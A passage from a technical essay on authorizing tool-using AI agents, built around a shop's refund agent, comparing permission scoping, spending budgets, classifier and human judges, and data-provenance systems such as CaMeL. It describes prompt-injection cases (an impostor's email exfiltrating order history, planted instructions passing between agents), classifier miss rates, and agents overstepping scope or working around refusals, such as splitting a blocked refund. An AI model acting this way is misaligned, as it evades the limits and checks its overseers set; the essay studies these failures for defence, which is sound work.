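while making sure that every call in the plan has at least one permission that allows it. Suppose the refund agent needs to look up an order and issue a refund. A permission for everything to do with orders covers 20 operations. Separate permissions for reading orders and for refunds cover four and three. The solver picks the pair, because 4 + 3 = 7 is less than 20. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique. Counting operations is also a crude measure of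 danger, since deleting a mailbox counts the same as reading one message.

When Zhu and colleagues gave the same job to language models, the three commercial models found the smallest set of permissions 70–83% of the time and the two open ones 20–34%. MiniScope added only 1–6% to running time, but it interrupts users. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, they had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. MiniScope can't limit a refund to order 4417 if the service's own permissions don't distinguish between orders.

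*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes an authorization server that uses a language model to decide whether each tool an agent requests fits the user's task. A trusted proxy sends the server the user's original words. For tasks that need one tool, the model's decisions were 96% accurate.

On tasks that needed three tools, the model approved only 57% of the needed tools. A task fails if the model refuses any one of them. If its errors were independent, it would approve all three 0.57³ ≈ 19% of the time, so about 81% of tasks would fail, which is close to the worst rate El Helou and colleagues report, 78%. The model did much better on a public dataset whose requests spelled out each step, approving 86% of the tools needed. A vague request, such as a clerk typing "sort this out for her", would probably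 get results closer to the 57%.

These three studies used language models from 2024 and 2025 and mostly artificial requests, so newer models may do better. In PAuth, a newer design, submitting a task authorizes only the specific operations that the task implies, and no permission remains afterwards. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which sets out the same approach, gives the example of moving a quarter of one's balance to another bank. No fixed permission can express that, because the amount depends on a balance that the agent has yet to look up. Dana would have the same problem if she asked for a refund of "the delivery charge on order 4417". PAuth is weakest when the task is vague, because the operations it implies are then open to interpretation.

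Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a classifier that reads the task with a fixed ceiling for each role and a list of banned combinations. This is more cautious, because a misread task can't take the agent beyond its role. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains the model itself to pass on less access when it delegates work to other agents. In its case study, a main agent investigating a boundary change gave an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst only the tools and files each needed, and still completed the task.

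### When a model writes the wrong policy

In the MiniScope tests, the commercial models usually granted enough access for the task, but often more than it needed. On tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many operations as necessary, and those of the open model Qwen3 allowed 2.19 times as many. The agent still finishes its work when a policy is too broad, so nobody has a reason to look at the policy, whereas one that is too narrow stops useful work and somebody complains.

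Progent's solver compares each new policy with the previous one, but it can't compare the first policy with what the user meant, so it doesn't catch this kind of error. Suppose Dana asks for a $60 refund on order 4417 and the model writes a rule that allows refunds of up to $100 on any order. The policy then allows the $90 refund on order 4502 from the start, and no later check will flag it.

The risk with updates is different, because the model writes them after reading material that an attacker may control. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that hostile text in a tool's result could loosen the limits in an earlier version of Progent. The solver now sends any such change for approval, which helps only if the approver is paying attention. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every change automatically as a worst case, so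 the 1.0% already includes careless approval. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

The safest arrangement is to let the model narrow a policy that a person has written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies part of this idea to coding agents. Before seeing any of the project's text, a model predicts what the task will need, and ordinary software turns that prediction into a limit that no helper agent can exceed. This limit is still a model's guess, so a broader one written by a person is worth having.

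Progent lets an organisation set fixed rules that take priority over the model's policy for a task. If a fixed rule allows a call, Progent does not check the model's narrower policy. A shop that wrote "allow refunds up to $100" as a fixed rule would therefore cancel the $60 limit for Dana's task. The shop should instead write "forbid refunds above $100", which leaves smaller refunds to the task's policy.

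### Limits on totals

Suppose the agent is clearing the overnight backlog of late-parcel refunds, and an attacker has sent fifty emails that each claim $100. Each refund is within the agent's limit, so all fifty pass their separate checks and the agent pays out $5,000.

A running budget adds a condition on the total. In Cedar, the owner could add this line to the `permit` rule:

`context.refundedToday + context.amount <= 100000`

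With this budget of $1,000 a day, the first ten refunds go through and the eleventh fails, so the attacker gets $1,000 instead of $5,000. Cedar doesn't store earlier requests, so the broker has to keep the total and supply it with each request. A total over the past 24 hours is safer than one that resets at midnight, which would let the attacker take $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after.

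The broker also has to check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if the total stands at $900 and two copies of the agent each request $100, the broker could approve both requests before recording either, and the total would reach $1,100. The broker releases the reservation if the refund fails. If the order system doesn't answer, it keeps the money reserved until it finds out whether the customer was paid.

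Thakker describes a case where the problem was entirely the total spent. Agents on one engineer's account spent roughly $500,000 on cloud services in about 36 hours and were eventually discovered through the bill. At that average rate of nearly $14,000 an hour, a $10,000 cap that tracked spending in real time would have stopped them in under an hour. His policy sets a cap for each session, but an account that runs many agents also needs an account-wide cap, because otherwise each new session gets a new allowance.

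Budgets are harder to share between agents than permissions are. If each of the twenty copies of the refund agent has its own $1,000 budget, together they can pay out $20,000. A single shared total prevents this, but every refund then depends on the one system that tracks it. The shop could instead split the $1,000 into twenty shares of $50, but then no copy could make Dana's $60 refund, even if the shop had paid out nothing else that day.

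Delegation has a similar gap. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), an agent's scope consists of the resources, types of action and classes of data it may use, plus a list of banned combinations of actions. Delegation can only narrow the permitted sets, as in Tallam's model, and add to the list of bans. This works well for permissions, but an agent with $100 left could give five helpers $100 each. Although no helper would have more than its parent, together they could spend $500, so the parent has to divide its budget among them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that Bounded Agents does track budgets and past actions within a session.

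To limit totals across different tools, the shop has to decide what to count. An agent that has used up its refund budget might issue store credit or send a replacement lamp. The shop can put a dollar value on those, but not easily on customer records. Reading 5,000 records in a night may be a data leak, even though each lookup is routine and legitimate on its own. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing before launch how the permissions of several agents might combine. That can show which agents need a joint limit, but someone still has to decide how high to set it.

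*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources against seven requirements for authorizing agents. It names limits on totals as one of two principal gaps, along with enforcement while the agent is running. This is the reviewers' judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the studies above, whose systems decide on one call or one set of permissions at a time. Dana's shop can manage with a single total for refunds and store credit because both go through the same broker. A company with several brokers, or with agents that spend money through outside providers, has no single place to keep the total.

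## Judging an action before it takes effect

The shop's policy sets limits in advance, but the agent still chooses each refund within them. Surapani and colleagues argue that authorization belongs at the moment of the tool call, because only then are the person's authority, the exact operation and its arguments all known. The shop can use a fixed rule, a second language model or a human reviewer to check each refund before it takes effect.

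### A rule, a model and a person

| | Fixed rule | Second model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Microseconds to tenths of a second | A fraction of a second, or several seconds if it reasons at length | Seconds to hours |
| Consistency | The same request always gets the same answer | Mostly steady, but wording can change the answer | Varies with workload and attention |
| Grasp of context | Only the fields it receives | The conversation too, if the shop supplies it | Potentially everything, including what a colleague mentioned at lunch |
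| Typical error | Allows a harmful action that nobody foresaw, or blocks an unusual but legitimate one | Mistakes a vague remark for permission | Approves without reading |

Suppose order 4417 contains a $60 lamp and a $30 shade, and Dana types "refund her for the lamp". The agent tries to refund $90. A rule that checks only the agent's $100 limit allows it. A model that compares the refund with Dana's message could catch the error, because she mentioned only the lamp. Dana would also catch it if she looked at the amount.

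The rule's strength is that the wording of a request can't change its result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a gate in which the agent's model proposes an action from a fixed list, a program with no model in it decides whether to allow the action, and a third component carries it out. If the program is correct and nothing bypasses it, no action it refuses will be carried out, but the rules in this example don't refuse the $90 refund.

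### A contest against fixed rules

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. A language model handled the conversation, and a separate rule engine decided on each transfer. By March 2026 the contest had produced 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions.

At the easiest level, the rules allowed almost any transfer, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. In about a quarter of the attempts, the model never initiated the transfer. At the strictest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and no one claimed the $5,000 prize.

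The 0% is limited evidence of how well the engine works, because the strictest policy gave the agent no permissions and a limit of $0, so any transfer would have meant that the engine was broken. The result shows that contestants who fooled the model still couldn't get a transfer past the engine, but not how well a realistic policy, such as one that allows refunds of up to $100, separates good transfers from bad ones. Contestants also chose their own levels, as Uchibeke acknowledges, and Uchibeke's company makes the engine.

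The delay was small. The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, not counting the network trip. Checking on the local machine took 174 milliseconds because every check had to start a new Python process.

### Error rates of a second model

The most detailed figures on using a model to judge actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode replaces most of those questions with a classifier, a second model that decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

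Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the process:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without the classifier. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later.
2. For everything else, a fast first pass answers only "block" or "allow", and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first pass says "block", the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step.
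4. If it still says "block", the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. A hijacked agent therefore can't use its explanations to sway the classifier, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up an order number or made it up, because that would require a record of where each value came from.

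| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic staff (March) | 10,000 actions | Wrongly stopped 0.4% |
| Real cases in which the agent overstepped (March) | 52 actions | Missed 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data (March) | 1,000 actions | Missed 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands (August) | 1,053 commands | Missed 11% |
| Invented attacks, after improvements (August) | Not stated | Missed 7%, down from 12% |

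The last two rows come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied the invented attacks and withheld some of them so that Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to the whole set. The August post doesn't include a new rate for actions wrongly stopped, so the 0.4% from March is still the latest figure.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for overeager agents, but also the least certain. It comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A clerk's instruction to "sort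 out order 4417" could be misread in the same way.

An outside stress test, summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave much worse results. The testers wrote 128 scenarios around four jobs, such as cleaning up old branches of a project and cancelling a computing job, and varied how vague the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 115 (81%) of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. It also wrongly stopped 22 of the 111 acceptable ones.

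The two miss rates measure different things. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions, while the stress test was designed to create ambiguity. The test's breakdown implies that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode had let those actions through at the first step. The system as a whole still failed in those cases, and an organization that exempts actions it considers harmless from judgement can make the same mistake. The test used an older model, Sonnet 4.6, so the August version may do better.

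### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August post, up from 93% in March. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but careful review could also produce a high rate. If 2 in 1,000 actions were harmful, a reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99.8% of all actions.

Better evidence comes from planting a dangerous request and counting how often it is stopped. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a practice environment without knowing what the study measured. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or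 more prompts.

Those testers had no code of their own at risk, so people at work may be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. But other evidence points the same way. Of the 16 people in a user study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge by. (Some reports had both problems.)

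This is consent fatigue, which a hijacked agent can also cause deliberately. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) examined software for running agents and found that none of the seven measurable products limited how many approval requests an agent could send during a run. A broker should cap the number of pending requests and merge duplicates.

A common response to approval fatigue is to have people approve a whole plan instead of each step. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce fatigue, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among products that already ask users to approve a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that people do read plans. But they may reject a plan because they want the code written differently,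 so the 39% doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans.

A plan gives more protection the more exact it is. Suppose Dana asks the agent to clear 300 late-parcel refunds. If the plan lists every order and amount, she can sort it by amount, check the largest and approve once instead of 300 times. If the plan is only "settle the late-parcel complaints", approving it lets the agent do whatever the customers' emails lead it to do. Approval would then have the same effect as "Always Allow", so the broker has to turn the approved plan into limits and ask again about anything outside them.

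Where no plan is possible, giving people better permission choices can help. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* let people allow an action once, always or within stated bounds. Participants chose a bounded permission 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary prompt. The study had 16 participants, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

### When almost every action is harmless

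Suppose the shop's agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful. A judge catches 80% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of the others. On an average day:

- it catches 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 harmful actions and misses 0.4;
- it wrongly stops 998 × 0.01 ≈ 10 good ones;
- 1.6 of its 11.6 stops are right, or about one in seven.

More generally, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of good actions that it wrongly stops, then

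share of stops that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

Because p is so small, f affects the result much more than c does. If a judge caught every harmful action but still stopped 1% of good ones, one in six of its stops would be correct. Keeping the catch rate at 80% and cutting wrong stops to 0.1% of good actions would make about six in ten correct.

Anthropic's two-pass design does much the same thing. With its March error rates and the same 2 harmful actions in 1,000, the comparison would be:

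| Judge | Harmful actions caught, of 2 | Good actions stopped | Stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 1.87 | 85 | 2% |
| Both passes | 1.66 | 4 | 29% |

The second pass catches about 0.2 fewer harmful actions a day and avoids 81 wrong stops. Error rates from coding work won't apply exactly to refunds, but the rarity of harm will affect the results in the same way.

If every action the model stops in the example went to a person, that person would review about 12 requests a day instead of 1,000, which is manageable. But if they refused only 17% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, the model and the person together would stop about 0.3 harmful actions a day, compared with 1.6 if the model's refusals were final. A reviewer with 12 requests and a reason for each would probably do better than that, but the shop should test this before letting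 reviewers overturn refusals.

Auto mode refuses an action without first asking a person, which gives the agent a chance to find a safer way. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. When a refusal is mistaken, the agent usually has to retry only once.

The share of actions that are harmful can also change suddenly. If an attacker's emails cause 50 harmful actions in 1,000, the same judge catches 40 and wrongly stops 9.5, so about four in five of its stops are correct. Staff who learned to ignore the judge's warnings when few actions were harmful will also ignore them during the attack, when most of the warnings are correct.

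### Which judge for which action

How closely the shop examines an action should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the shop could undo it. Tallam sorts actions by whether a system can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and would require the policy to explicitly permit any action in the last group.

| Action | If it is wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order 4417 | Little harm from one lookup | Rule |
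| Add a note to the order | A clerk deletes the note | Rule |
| Refund the $60 that Dana asked for | A small loss, though the customer may not send it back | Rule that compares the order and amount with her request |
| Email a customer in the agent's own words | The shop can't unsend it | Rule for the recipient, then a model for the text |
| Refund $150 | A larger loss that is hard to recover | Rule, then a supervisor |
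| Erase a customer's record | Gone for good, unless there is a backup | Rule, then a model, then a person |
| Raise the agent's own limit | It weakens every later check | Rule that always refuses |

The rule always comes first because it takes the fewest resources to run and no argument can change its result. The model then checks only what a rule can't assess, and the person reviews a handful of requests a day. A later check should never overturn a rule's refusal. If the shop wants a supervisor to be able to allow a $150 refund, the rule should send refunds in that range to a supervisor instead of refusing them. Anthropic follows a similar order. Its permission rules apply before the classifier does, and the classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic still recommends that a person review serious changes to live systems.

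The person approving an action should have a reason to examine it and some independence from whoever made the request. In the ServiceNow case, the agent asked for confirmation from the person who had started the conversation, and that person was the attacker. A supervisor who sees a $150 refund on a separate screen provides a real second check. Dana confirming her own request a moment later mostly protects against mistakes by the agent.

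### More answers than yes and no

A plain refusal often stops useful work that needed only a small change. Tallam's architecture has six ways to interrupt an action:

| Interruption | What happens | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The action waits while a check finishes | The broker holds a refund while it confirms that Dana may still issue refunds |
| Escalate | Someone with more authority decides | The $150 refund goes to a supervisor |
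| Narrow | The action goes ahead with less access | The agent gets a customer's delivery address but not her payment history |
| Modify | The broker rewrites the action before it runs | "Erase this record" becomes "hide it and erase it in 30 days" |
| Defer | The action waits for an event, up to a deadline | A lost-parcel refund waits for the carrier to confirm the loss |
| Roll back | The system reverses what has already happened | The agent issued store credit twice, so the broker cancels the second credit |

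Pause and defer differ in what happens when time runs out. A deferred action that reaches its deadline goes back for another decision, perhaps by a person. A paused action resumes when its time limit, if it has one, expires, so a slow check could let a refund proceed unchecked. In Tallam's scheme, an ordinary refusal is a pause that never ends. The shop should either set no limit on a pause or treat an expired pause as a refusal.

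Modify works much better for some changes than others. Replacing a customer's card number with a reference does no harm, and the agent can continue with the reference. Cutting a $90 refund to $60 is riskier, because the broker would be guessing what Dana meant and a customer might get the wrong amount. It's better to refuse the refund and tell the agent why.

Rolling back an action is the hardest part. Until the order system accepts a refund, stopping it leaves nothing to undo. Afterwards, the shop has to reverse it with a second action, such as charging the customer again, which may fail. If another agent has acted on the same order, undoing the refund can interfere with that agent's action. Tallam lists such clashes among the unsolved problems.

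Two other methods avoid the need to undo anything. The shop can stage work for review, so that the agent lists the overnight refunds and none is paid until a clerk releases it in the morning. It can also run an action in a reversible form, for example by holding an email in the outbox for ten minutes or keeping a refund pending for an hour. A delay helps only if a person or a second check examines the action during that time.

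Existing software doesn't yet do everything the designs describe. Uchibeke's specification allows a request to be sent to a person as one of the possible answers, but the March version of the software hadn't implemented this.

The shop also has to plan for what the agent does after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes a software practitioner who refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary. The shop's agent, if it can't refund $150, might try two refunds of $75. After repeated refusals on one task, the broker should stop the task and bring in a person.

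### Approving one exact action

An approval protects the shop only if the action that runs is the one the judge examined. Suppose a supervisor approves a $150 refund on order 4417, and the broker records only "refund approved for this task". If the agent then submits a $150 refund on order 4502, the approval covers that too. The agent may have been hijacked, or may have rebuilt the request from memory and got the order number wrong.

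Kodathala and colleagues take their remedy from European payment law, which ties the code that a customer enters to the amount and payee on the screen. If either changes, the code stops working. For the refund, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The broker rewrites the agent's request in one standard form. "$150", "150.00" and "15000 cents" all become the same entry.
2. It stores that form and computes a fingerprint of it, which covers the agent, the person, the operation, the order and the amount.
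3. It draws the approval screen from the stored form. Any explanation from the agent appears separately, marked as untrusted.
4. The supervisor approves. The approval contains the fingerprint and an expiry time, and works once.
5. The broker carries out the stored request and ignores any new version from the agent.

*Faramesh* (2026) argues that a rule can't be applied consistently to an agent's raw output, because the agent can write the same action in many ways. For example, a rule that blocks refunds above "100" might miss "1e2.5" or an amount in another currency.

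Many products don't yet ensure that the action taken is the one that was approved. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten products and could measure how closely the action matched the approval in eight. In four of those eight, the action could still change after approval.

They also tested what happens when the approver reads the agent's description of a request instead of the request itself. Fifteen language models acted as approvers, and some of the descriptions left out a harmful detail. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they read the agent's wording and 98% when trusted software generated the approval screen from the actual request. With the software-generated screen, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the size of the benefit for a human supervisor is unknown.

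Matching the request exactly still leaves two gaps. The first is that the order may change while the request waits for the supervisor, for example if Dana refunds it by hand. The order system must therefore run its own check for a second refund when it pays, even if the supervisor has approved the request.

The second affects coding agents more. After a developer approves `python3 setup.py`, the agent can still change what the command does by editing `setup.py`, as with an approved test command. The fingerprint therefore has to cover the file's contents too, and the developer still has to read the file to know what she is approving.

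## When a permitted action is still the wrong one

Suppose the shop has also given the refund agent an email tool so it can write to customers about their refunds. Dana asks the agent to deal with the latest message about order 4417. Someone posing as the customer wrote that message, and it ends with a request to send the account's order history to an outside address. The agent looks up the history and emails it there.

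Every check passes because the agent's certificate is genuine, Dana did start the task, and the policy lets the agent read order histories and send email. The shop doesn't restrict recipients, because customers often write from a second address or want a copy sent to an insurer. The email goes out, and a stranger learns where the customer lives and what she has bought. A second model or a supervisor might have caught the email, though both miss some cases.

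### Stretching a task without an attacker

An agent can misuse its access even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Dana types "sort out the complaint about the lamp on order 4417", and the agent refunds the $60. It then looks up the 30 other customers who bought that lamp and emails each of them that theirs may be faulty too. The shop's policy limits refunds to the order Dana named but has no such limit for lookups or email, so all 60 extra calls go through. Contacting those customers may be a good idea, but it amounts to a product recall, which a support clerk has no authority to start.

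Surapani and colleagues give a less obvious case, an email whose body contains customer data from a different task, though the recipient may be correct and every field properly filled in. They find a similar weakness in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud identity systems. These systems can restrict an agent to certain kinds of tool or give it a role, but the agent's credential doesn't record which task justifies a call, and the check doesn't depend on what the agent has just read. A policy that allows an agent to read a confidential file and to send email therefore also allows it to send an email right after reading the file.

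### Whose authority and whose words

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as an authorization failure, though people usually describe it as a language problem that calls for a better filter. The impostor had no right to the order history but got the agent to use Dana's access. On this view, the damage depends on how much authority the agent has when it reads the message, not on how clever the message is. A filter helps, but an attacker can try again. If a filter misses 2% of malicious emails and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

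The shop's checks used only half of the necessary information. Surapani and colleagues describe each half as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The delegation graph shows who passed authority to whom, and the provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can go.

| | Delegation graph | Provenance graph |
|---|---|---|
| The email to the outside address | Dana → refund agent → email tool | Impostor's message → recipient; order system → body of the email |
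| What the shop can learn from it | The agent may send email for Dana | An outsider's text chose who would receive a customer's data |

The mailbox belongs in the delegation graph because the agent needs permission to read it, and in the provenance graph because it supplies text written by other people. The delegation graph supports sending the email. The provenance graph shows that the address came from an incoming message, but that would also be true if a genuine customer asked the shop to reply to a new address. The shop has to use both graphs to decide whether the writer of the message had the authority to choose who receives this history.

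Searching the message for suspicious wording wouldn't have helped much, because an attacker's address looks like any other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content.

Surapani and colleagues propose labeling every input with its source and requiring fresh authorization before an agent that has read untrusted text can send or change anything. This resembles Thakker's advice for coding agents and has the same drawback for a refund agent that reads customers' messages all day. The labels also have to be stored with the data. Otherwise, if the agent saves the impostor's address as a note on the account and finds it again a week later, the address will look like the shop's own data.

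### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

A finer method tracks each value separately, so that one hostile message doesn't make the whole task suspect. A leading example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into two models, one that may act and one that may read untrusted text.

Suppose Dana tells the agent to send the order history to the address in the customer's message. CaMeL would first turn her request into a short program, roughly like this:

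```python
message = read_message(order=4417)
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the reply address", message)
history = get_order_history(order=4417)
send_email(to=address, body=history)
```

The rest follows the account of CaMeL given by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*.

1. **A trusted plan.** The privileged model writes the program from Dana's request alone. It never reads the customer's message.
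2. **A separate model for untrusted text.** The quarantined model reads the message and returns an address. It has no tools, so hostile text can make it return a wrong address but can't make it send anything.
3. **Labels on values.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Here `address` comes from an incoming message, and only the shop and the customer's registered address may receive `history`.
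4. **A check at each tool call.** Before `send_email` runs, a policy written in Python examines the arguments and their labels. This policy requires the recipient to be someone who may read the body, so it refuses to send the history to the impostor's address.

The policy would also block the shop from sending the copy if the genuine customer wanted it at her work address, which the shop doesn't have on file. CaMeL fails to complete some useful tasks for this reason.

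If Dana had asked only for a refund, the program would contain no email step, and nothing in the message could add one. But the program above does send an email, so an attacker can still try to change where it goes, and the labels are needed to prevent that.

None of this protects against an ordinary lie. If the program refunds $60 whenever a customer reports a lost parcel, a dishonest customer can get the money by making a false report. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, because untrusted data selects between steps that were already in the plan. The paper doesn't count it as a breach of CaMeL's guarantee. The shop would need the carrier's records to catch the lie.

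### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly every attack and kept task performance comparable in its original evaluation on AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used for Progent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) explains the two injections that succeeded. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document, which the attacker had altered. CaMeL's designers consider that outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. The other was an artefact of the scoring, which counted the agent's word-for-word quotation of hotel reviews as a successful attack.

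Newer tests confirm that CaMeL stops attacks but show a much higher cost in tasks.

| System and test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, all of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| CaMeL, banking tasks, policies off | 5 of 622 | 67–71% |
| CaMeL, banking tasks, policies on | 0 of 588 | 37.5% |
| Randori, banking tasks | 2 of 1,296 | 65–75% |

The first row comes from *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system that completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL to run the comparison, so the 30% figure may be unfair to CaMeL. CaMeL is sensitive to set-up because its planning model has to write the program before any tool returns a result. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that agents needed a description of each tool's output format to complete a reasonable number of tasks. Progent also completed 59 tasks in the *SecureClaw*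 comparison, but at least 20 attacks got past it.

The other rows come from Garby and colleagues, who counted only the CaMeL runs that finished. Turning the policies on stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded, but it also nearly halved the number of tasks completed. This result may understate how useful the policies are, because the plan alone blocks most of these attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use, and a well-informed attacker would concentrate on the other 47.

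The banking test has only 16 tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But another system, TypeGuard, also completed fewer tasks when its developers turned its policies on, falling from 15 of 21 messaging tasks to 8. They observe that many of the tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would allow.

Two of the five successful attacks got past the plan. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. Telling the refund agent to do whatever customers ask would create the same problem.

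In Randori, Garby and colleagues' own agent, the planning model can approve the use of particular untrusted data before it has read any. This lets Randori complete tasks such as paying a bill from a file, but it also explains the two successful attacks, in which the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without these approvals, Randori blocked that attack but completed fewer tasks, for example 62.5% instead of 75% with one model. Garby and colleagues see this as the limit of any defence based on where data came from, because an origin label can't distinguish a forged bill from a real one in the same file.

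### When one agent's data becomes another's instruction

Labels can get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL separately on three agents: one that read a database, one that sent notifications, and an orchestrator that assigned work to both. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the same information to an outside address.

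The orchestrator handled the summary as untrusted data, but then pasted it into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its plan included the extra email. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about what users may ask for, any group of agents with an untrusted source of data can fail this way, even if each agent is secure by itself.

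The proposed remedy splits each request from one agent to another into two parts. The first is an instruction, which may not contain anything that came from a tool. The second holds the values from tools, with their labels, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads it. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the remedy.

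Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to their target might still succeed. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how much CaMeL adds to the newest models.

On another multi-agent test, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Adding the remedy lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. None of these runs used security policies, which Garby and colleagues found to be the part that reduces task completion most.

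Open-ended work may be harder to protect. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that change as the agent works. One, a model trained to resist injections, completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack but only 53.4% of AgentDyn's, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. Such tasks should be even harder to complete with a plan written in advance.

The extra language-model use varies greatly with the design. For agents that operate a screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) puts it at 1.88 times for a CaMeL-style system and 29.6 times for one based on Fides, another system that labels data. The Fides version resends the full history to the planning model at every step.

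### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Better software can't remove all of these losses. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program before a step that would break a rule. A broker that allows or refuses each call is a monitor of this kind. It has no information about what the agent will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation shows at some definite point in the run and nothing afterwards can put it right. If P(σ) means that run σ obeys the rule, and σ[..i] is the first i steps of that run, then the first condition is:

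if P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is false for some i.

The rule "no email after reading a customer's record" meets both conditions. The monitor only has to track whether the agent has read a record. Ordinary access control meets them too, since the violation occurs at the forbidden call.

A broker can't enforce the rule "Every customer who returns a lamp eventually gets a refund", because however long a customer has waited, the agent could still refund her next. Adding a deadline of five days sets a definite point at which the rule is broken. The broker still can't enforce it, because it can block the agent's actions but can't stop time from passing.

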